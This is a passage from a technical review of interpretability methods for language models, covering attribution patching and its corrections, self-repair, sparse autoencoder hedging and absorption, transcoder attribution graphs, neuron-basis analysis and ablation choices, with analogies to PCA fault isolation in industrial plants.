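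Those edges matter most for finding a circuit. EAP-IG's circuits preserved the network's behaviour at least as well as the simpler method's on all six tasks. For subject-verb agreement, the simpler method's top 100 or 200 edges did not form a connected path from input to output. The accuracy of the full ranking matters more for work such as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), which compares rankings of all the edges across different kinds of problem.

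Both edge methods also need a second input that lines up with the first, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. It's easy to create one for a question about capitals by swapping one country for another, but a long, open-ended answer may have no clear matching input.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with a second-order term, as in the RBC example. For a network,

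exact effect − estimated effect = ½δ'Hδ + remainder,

where the matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. For the index x'Mx, H is 2M and the remainder is zero. For a network, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the change in activation, so it is small for small changes but can dominate for large ones.

The correction needs only the product of the Hessian and δ, so the software doesn't have to calculate the whole Hessian, which would take a lot of computation. The software calculates the gradient, multiplies it by δ, and differentiates the result. This takes two backward passes instead of one.

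Zhang and Wang show that correcting with only the curvature of the patched component's own activation function fails, though it would take less computation. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how the rest of the network processes the changed activation. In a PCA monitor, which is an extreme case, each sensor reading enters the calculation unchanged, so it has no local curvature, and all the curvature comes from the index.

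For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K steps and correct each one separately. The bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K². They tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. One task was to supply the name missing from the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink. The others were to complete facts and to choose a later year. The next table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

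| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

With five steps, the error fell by 82% on Llama, the largest reduction among the models with at least 8 billion parameters. On Pythia, the change in activation was so large that a single correction more than doubled the error. On prompts about facts, five steps reduced the error by only 6% to 23%, depending on the model, and left it at 32% or more. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time gave almost the same errors on these prompts, including 64% on Pythia after ten steps. That method must converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so either ten steps are far too few for these prompts or the measured effects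 include something the gradients do not capture.

The correction also helps identify the most important heads. On the year task with GPT-2, five steps raised the share of the top five heads that the method identified from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the name task, one correction raised the share of the top 20 from 95% to 100%. For example, head 11 in layer 4 had an exact effect of 0.77, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The correction hardly changed the ranking across the full list of heads.

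Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, divided by the original estimate, to flag estimates that may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with an error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio for the layer 4 head was 1.32, so this threshold would have flagged it. On GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

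Other remedies change how the gradient travels back through the network. Relevance patching replaces the gradients with coefficients from a separate set of propagation rules. GIM changes the gradient calculation for softmax, the function that makes a head's attention weights sum to one. When one position loses weight, the others gain, and this redistribution can make an important position's gradient too small.

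How well GIM performs depends on the measure. In one comparison on Pythia-410M, it reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, reached 2.9%, and the second-order correction reached 1.0%. But for the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was designed to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate each head's effect.

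### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Some of the errors follow a pattern, so exact measurements of a few components can improve the estimates for others. For the index x'Mx, the first-order estimate of a fall is never too low, because the diagonal entries of M cannot be negative. This is not guaranteed for a network, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, find that the errors of many components on the same prompt have the same sign.

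The GUIDED-AP method first sorts a layer's components by the size of their estimates and measures a small sample from across the range. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of the budget to exactly measure the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact measurements per layer of 14,336 neurons on Gemma-2-9B, the method's average error on three tasks was 17% to 26% lower than that of a comparison method that used the same running time to verify only the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the error was 14% to 18% lower. The method improved the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes more than the identification of the top components, since both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma.

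The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

GUIDED-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same kind. On factual completion, this reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, however, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that the earlier measurements oversampled heads with large estimates, whose errors may not have been typical. They project that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the earlier measurements used.

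### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later components, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9 for that effect and +0.1 for the total, which is a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation, so the component gets a higher score. AtP\* combines GradDrop with the exact attention weights.

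In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, GradDrop recovered several important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. In two of the three largest cases, the neuron's direct effect was 5 and 12 times its total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects. Averaging over many prompts reduced GradDrop's benefit, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

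The effects of two sensor faults can also cancel in a residual. In the three-sensor example, the second fault could reduce the first sensor's RBC to zero. That cancellation is exact, so a more accurate calculation would not reveal the first sensor's fault. In the network example, however, exact patching gives the correct total of +1.

### Later components that compensate

Even exact patching can understate how much a component contributes, because later components may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output from other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the predicted word.

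McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's direct contribution to the predicted word with how much that word's score dropped when they overwrote the layer. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since overwriting a layer can also disrupt later ones.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what an attention head contributes to the correct word's score and how much the score falls when the head is overwritten. If a head contributes 0.5 and overwriting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured it for individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text for each. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token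 to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so overwriting the head raised the correct word's score.

Part of the explanation is simple rescaling. Before calculating its final scores, the network divides the running total by a number S, which measures its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S', and every other contribution grows. The change in the correct word's score is

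(S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in the head's direct contribution.

If the original score is 15, S/S' is 1.02 and the head's contribution falls by 0.5, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is close to the drop of 0.2 in the previous example, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

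Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally work against the prediction. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the correct name to the output in the name task, and two later heads partly suppress it. When researchers remove the three copying heads, the two later heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this case to those two heads.

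Exact patching correctly measures what happens to the output when a component changes, but not how much the component contributes while the others work normally. Measuring only the component's direct contribution to the output avoids this problem, but Kramár and colleagues point out that it misses components that matter only because later ones use their output.

Compensation is more like the action of a plant's control loops than like smearing. In the Tennessee Eastman fault involving the condenser's cooling water, the controllers returned most variables to normal, so anyone looking only at those variables would have underestimated the disturbance.

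### False scores in exact arithmetic

In one sense, an internal component is not responsible for the output if overwriting its activation leaves the output unchanged. Attribution patching can give such a component a high score, but overwriting the activation and running the model once will reveal the error. A smeared contribution, by contrast, is already calculated correctly, so a more exact method would not remove it.

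For the index x'Mx, the linearisation error is mᵢᵢδ², which involves only a diagonal entry of M. Smearing comes from the off-diagonal entries in (Mx)ᵢ, which affect the estimated and exact changes equally, so correcting the linearisation error does not remove smearing. In the three-sensor example, the correction only reduces the healthy sensors' scores from 16.2 and 6.4 to their RBCs, 8.1 and 3.2.

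Exact patching can produce something much closer to smearing when it changes only part of an activation. Researchers sometimes suspect that a network stores a concept along one direction v in the space of activations, where v has length one. They then overwrite only the part of the activation along v. If the activation is b in the run they edit and a in the other, it becomes

b + vv'(a − b).

The matrix vv' has the same form as PP' in a PCA model with one component. Its off-diagonal entries can carry a difference in one part of the activation into another.

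Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the output but is 0 on both prompts. Neither number therefore makes the outputs differ between the prompts. If v weights both numbers equally, every entry of vv' is ½, and patching along v changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes, so the direction appears to carry the concept, although the network never uses it that way.

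*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains this illusion using linear algebra. The patch uses a direction that combines two others: one that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, and one that has an effect but does not normally distinguish the prompts. Projecting onto this combined direction produces the false result, as it does with a smeared fault.

Overwriting the whole activation avoids this mixing. In the example, it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. The difference also shows up in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that patching the whole activation keeps 90% of its effect when the attention weights are held fixed. Using training to choose the direction to patch adds an extra effect that runs largely through those weights.

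## Learned dictionaries and attribution graphs

A plant's PCA model compresses many readings into a few scores and then expands the scores again, which causes smearing. Researchers who study neural networks often compress and expand activations in a similar way because they find the compressed form easier to interpret.

Anthropic (2023) argued that a network's individual neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. Researchers train a second, much simpler network to recover these directions.

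### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder processes one activation x in two steps:

z = σ(Ex + c) and x̂ = Dz + d.

The first step encodes x as a list z, whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step builds a reconstruction, x̂, from the active latents. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d so that the squared length of x − x̂ is small while few latents are active.

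A feature, in this context, is a concept that the network represents. Ideally, each latent would correspond to one feature.

If σ, c and d were removed and E and D were the loading matrices P' and P, this would be a PCA model. The remaining differences are large:

| | PCA model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Directions available | Fewer than the number of variables | Usually more than the number of dimensions (overcomplete) |
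| Directions used for one input | All of them | A few, which vary between inputs (sparse) |
| Compression | Linear | Nonlinear |
| Effect of adding a direction | The existing ones stay the same | The existing ones can change |

### One direction for two features

Suppose features a and b usually occur together and have perpendicular unit directions. An activation containing both is then (1, 1), and one containing only a is (1, 0). A dictionary with a single latent learns their average direction, v = (1, 1)/√2.

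When the input contains only a, compression gives 0.71 and expansion gives (0.5, 0.5), leaving a residual of (+0.5, −0.5). Feature b is absent from the input, and in that sense innocent, but it is as large as a in both the reconstruction and the residual.

While the latent is active, the calculation is the same as in the two-sensor plant model, so the smearing is identical. But if the latent activates only above a threshold of 0.8, an input containing only a does not activate it. The reconstruction is then zero and the residual is (1, 0), so nothing smears onto b. Each set of active latents smears differently, so researchers cannot calculate one matrix in advance that covers every input, as engineers can for PCA.

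A second latent can remove the problem by letting a sparse autoencoder give each feature its own direction. PCA with two components would also reproduce every input, but if a and b are equally common, its components would still be their sum and difference.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that sparse autoencoders mix features in this way when they have too few latents. They call the effect hedging. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so they began with artificial activations made from two perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with one latent.

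In one test, a parent feature occurred in 25% of inputs. A child feature occurred in a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent should have learned only the parent, but it also learned about a quarter as much of the child.

PCA gives almost the same mixture. If there are no thresholds or constants and the same weights compress and expand the data, the best single direction is the first principal component of the uncentred data. This is the main eigenvector of the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), and it contains 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent. Replacing the pure parent with this mixture lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038, so training favours the mixture.

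With this direction, an input containing only the parent is reconstructed as (0.95, 0.22), leaving a residual of (0.05, −0.22). The residual is about four times as large for the absent child as for the parent, similar to the three-sensor example, where a healthy sensor had the largest residual.

Chanin and colleagues also varied the relation between the features:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned only one of them, although the constant d absorbed some of the other.
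- When they were positively correlated but each could occur alone, the latent mixed them unless the penalty on active latents was strong.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help.

In both correlated cases, an autoencoder with two latents learned the true features.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real language models by training autoencoders on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents and training on another 250 million. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent represents. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space of the new ones, compared with an autoencoder trained on the same number of tokens without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions.

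Tests on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, covered dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. All of them showed hedging, and it was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer. A separate test added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new one's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the parent and child pattern, although it is only one example.

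### Feature absorption

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes a different error, absorption, more likely. For example, a latent for US cities might fail to activate for New York and Detroit because each city has its own latent, which also encodes that the city is in the US.

The parent and child features show why this happens. The correct two-latent dictionary has one latent for each feature, and an input with both features activates both. In the alternative, the first latent activates only when the parent occurs alone, and the second represents parent and child together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the correct one activates 0.30 latents per input on average and the alternative activates 0.25. The pressure to use few latents therefore favours the alternative.

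Absorption is closer to the opposite of smearing, because a feature that is present gets no score from its own latent. Absorption also leaves no residual, so a researcher who checks only the reconstruction error will miss it.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own. The smallest ones must therefore learn general features without gaps. But as Chanin and colleagues point out, these inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. Reducing their weight in training balances absorption against hedging. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures but did not eliminate either error.

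### The wrong number of active latents

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that other values distort the latents. Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference instead, trading a simpler description against a more accurate reconstruction.

The first test used five artificial features, with two present on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from there. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each came to include some of it.

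The second test used 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. The dictionary recovered all 50 only when L0 was 11. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. When both dictionaries could use only five latents, the mixed one reconstructed the inputs better than the correct one, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error, so training will not settle on it.

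Choosing L0 resembles choosing the number of principal components. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that fault isolation worked best when the number of components matched the number of hidden sources in their simulation. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to either choice. Adding a component to a PCA model never increases the error, and when L0 is low, the error can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one.

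The analogy is imperfect, because the number of components determines both how many directions a PCA model has and how many it uses for each input, while a dictionary has separate settings for these. A poor choice is also easier to correct in PCA, because an engineer can add components without changing the existing ones. In contrast, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a dictionary with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct dictionary.

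For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another. Latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Dictionaries with an L0 of around 200 also did best on tests of whether a few latents could identify a known concept. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100. They caution that the similarity is sometimes almost flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

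### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not how the network computes the next one. Much of that computation happens in MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a language model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a typical autoencoder direction combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes a circuit hard to trace. They studied an alternative, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a wider layer with few active latents.

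Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. From these they build an attribution graph for one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store its attention weights and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and keep both fixed.
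2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction. Add the difference between the two back as a constant, called an error node.
3. Draw an edge from each active latent, input token and error node to the later latents and outputs that it affects.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

The error nodes guarantee that this local replacement model gives exactly the original output on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder has captured the computation.

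The edge from latent s to latent t is

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

where the weight includes every route through the fixed attention and the direct connections between layers. The edges into a latent add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Kodak's engineers used the same formula when they divided a principal component score into bars, each a reading times a loading. Since everything between the two latents is linear, the edges also avoid the linearisation error of attribution patching. The approximation lies in the transcoder and the fixed attention instead.

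Smearing can still distort the edges. Suppose a layer's output contains features a and c but not b. The transcoder has an accurate latent for c but only one latent for a and b, as in the earlier example. One later latent reads a, and another reads b and c:

| | Edge from the c latent | Edge from the a–b latent | Edge from the error node | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent that reads a | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
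| Latent that reads b and c | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The totals are correct, but in the first row, half of a's effect comes from an error node, which nobody can interpret. In the second row, the a–b latent appears to help activate a latent that doesn't read a or anything else the a–b latent represents on this input. The error node cancels this false edge, but a researcher who looks only at the named latents will see the edge and not the cancellation.

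When Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output, they take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to one. In the second row, this gives 50% of the influence to the c latent and 25% each to the a–b latent and the error node, although the true share of c is 100%.

To include indirect effects, they put the scaled edges in a matrix A and add up the influence of paths of every length:

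B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

A false edge early in the graph can therefore add to the apparent influence of everything before it.

### What the error nodes contain

The simplest test of a transcoder is to run the model with it and leave out the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this on prompts where the 18-layer model gave the right next token with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the most likely token matched the original model's in only half of cases. This transcoder's average reconstruction error was 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token.

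They also measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. Here are both scores for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

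| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the better graph, 39% of the influence on the output therefore starts at error nodes. The two graphs have similar completeness, and path length probably explains much of their difference in replacement. If a fifth of the influence is lost to errors at each step, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

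Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which removes more information. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default version, with 55 nodes, had 0.70.

Error nodes can also hide what a safety researcher wants to find. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request containing words with scrambled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Unusual prompts are more likely to produce large errors because they differ from the transcoder's training data.

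Like a high SPE in a plant, a large error node is a sign that the model does not fit the input. But no edges lead into an error node, so the graph does not show where the error came from.

### Testing whether the mechanism is the same

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing latents in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

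In one case, Haiku was adding 36 and 59, and the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the activations of the latents for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the activations of the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

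They also switched off each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents. The influence predicted by the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This supports using the graphs to decide what to investigate, though many individual predictions could still be wrong.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they seem. When attention is fixed, the experiment will almost certainly confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Checking whether the indirect effects also match is a more informative test. To get visible effects, the researchers often had to reverse latents instead of setting them to zero, and they usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

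A broader test made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew from layer to layer. Better reconstruction does not guarantee a more faithful mechanism. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, and after several layers the size of their responses was further from the original model's.

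Some differences between graphs come from the transcoder design. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated Copenhagen steps into latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits part of the mechanism if the original model relies on the repeated exchange.

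Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, B, to a latent that activates on text following "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on where attention was directed. Further investigation was needed to find latents that seem to mark the correct option.

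### The return to individual neurons

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advised engineers to isolate faults by looking at each variable alone, unless the model's components have a clear physical meaning. In a network, the neurons correspond to the variables and the latents to the components, so the equivalent advice would be to discard latents without a clear meaning and return to the neurons. A graph that includes every neuron has no compression step and needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, so this kind of smearing cannot occur.

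However, a clear meaning is not enough to justify keeping a latent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. An engineer can check a component's physical meaning against knowledge of the plant. The closest equivalent for a latent is to change it and test a prediction about the effect.

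Neurons pose a similar problem because, unlike sensors, they do not come with labels. However, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons are much easier to label than researchers had believed. Cammarata treated each neuron as two halves, one for positive activations and one for negative, and estimated that about 90% of the halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job. On this view, many apparently unrelated responses arise because a neuron extends its original job to neighbouring cases during training.

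Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but adds "John" for both.

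Neurons would still be impractical if a circuit needed too many of them. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits from neurons. The two groups used different models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

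In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

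*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An attribution graph, by contrast, starts with roughly a hundred active latents per token. This comparison is too favourable to the latents because a transcoder leaves part of the computation in error nodes, but it shows why researchers wanted a compressed description.

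Examining neurons one at a time can also miss information that lies in the relation between units, as in the example of the five thermometers. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

The chemometric advice therefore applies most clearly when checking a result. If a graph built from latents gives one of them an important role, researchers can look for the same role in the neurons, where no reconstruction could have created it. Neurons are already useful in some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Steering with neurons worked about as well as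 steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

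## Replacing and removing components inside a network

Fault reconstruction replaces a suspect reading with the value that agrees best with the other readings. Researchers also replace activations inside networks, a method called ablation, usually to find out how much worse a network does without one of its components. They have to choose the replacement themselves, because a network has no fault to correct and no normal state to restore. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

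### What to put in a component's place

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when the component has the value a instead. The component's score is the average loss, which measures how far M(x, a) is from the ordinary output M(x). For language models, the loss is often the KL divergence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, discuss these replacements and propose the last one:

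| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The effect of a component that outputs nothing |
| Mean | The average of A over the task's inputs | The effect of losing whatever sets this input apart from the average |
| Resample | A(x'), where x' is another input chosen at random | The effect of receiving information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched input, such as the same sentence with other names | The effect of the details that differ between the two inputs |
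| Conditional | A random draw from the distribution of A given the other activations | The effect of information that only this component has |
| Optimal | The constant a\* that gives the lowest average loss | The loss that remains with the best possible constant |

The earlier example of patching between sentences about France and Italy is a counterfactual ablation.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. One network outputs the activation a itself, and another outputs (a − 5)², which is 1 on every input. With squared error as the loss, the scores are:

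| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (a − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second network, the output is the same whether the component's activation is 4 or 6, so the network gets no information about the input from the component. Zero ablation still gives it a very large score because 0 is far from any value the component normally takes. Mean ablation gives it a score of 1 because the component's average activation, 5, never occurs.

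The same thing can happen in a real model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital. The comparison with random neurons, a standard control, did not reveal this.

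Conditional replacement is the closest match to fault reconstruction, but it is less useful inside a network. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. An estimate based on them would therefore be roughly the original activation, and the score would be close to zero however much the network relied on the neuron. In a plant, the estimate is informative because a faulty reading differs from it, but there is no such difference in a network that is running normally.

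### The best constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component can harm the output. Deletion removes information that the network needs, and spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and only one component indicates which is right. Without that information, the best output is 50% for each answer, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69. If the component's activation is instead replaced with its activation on an input where the other answer is right, the network is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

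Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by choosing

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's average loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might pick. The best constant is the mean activation if the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the activation, with a slope unrelated to the activation's value. Otherwise there is usually no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

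They tested the method on the name task with GPT-2 Small, scoring all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also agreed best with counterfactual ablation; their rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.59 to 0.83 for the other methods. Unlike counterfactual ablation, it does not need matched inputs.

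In another experiment, Li and Janson hid the subject of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" from GPT-2 XL, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. When they hid the subject with an optimal constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the correct answer's lost probability. When they used random noise, as earlier researchers had, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Using the constant also resulted in lower scores for layers that seem unimportant. These differences make the result easier to interpret, but nobody has independently established which layers retrieve the fact.

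Other researchers have since adopted the method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains an optimal constant for each component in advance and uses it as the replacement when searching for circuits.

### How optimal ablation differs from reconstruction

RBC and optimal ablation both choose the replacement by optimisation. RBC optimises it separately for each measurement to lower an index of abnormality, while optimal ablation fits one constant to a whole data set to keep the task loss low. A high RBC suggests that a variable is faulty, whereas a high optimal ablation score means that a working network relies on the component.

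The two can be compared exactly if the constant is fitted to a plant's index instead of a task loss. Replacing reading i with a changes the index to

(the lowest value that changing reading i can reach) + mᵢᵢ(a − r)²,

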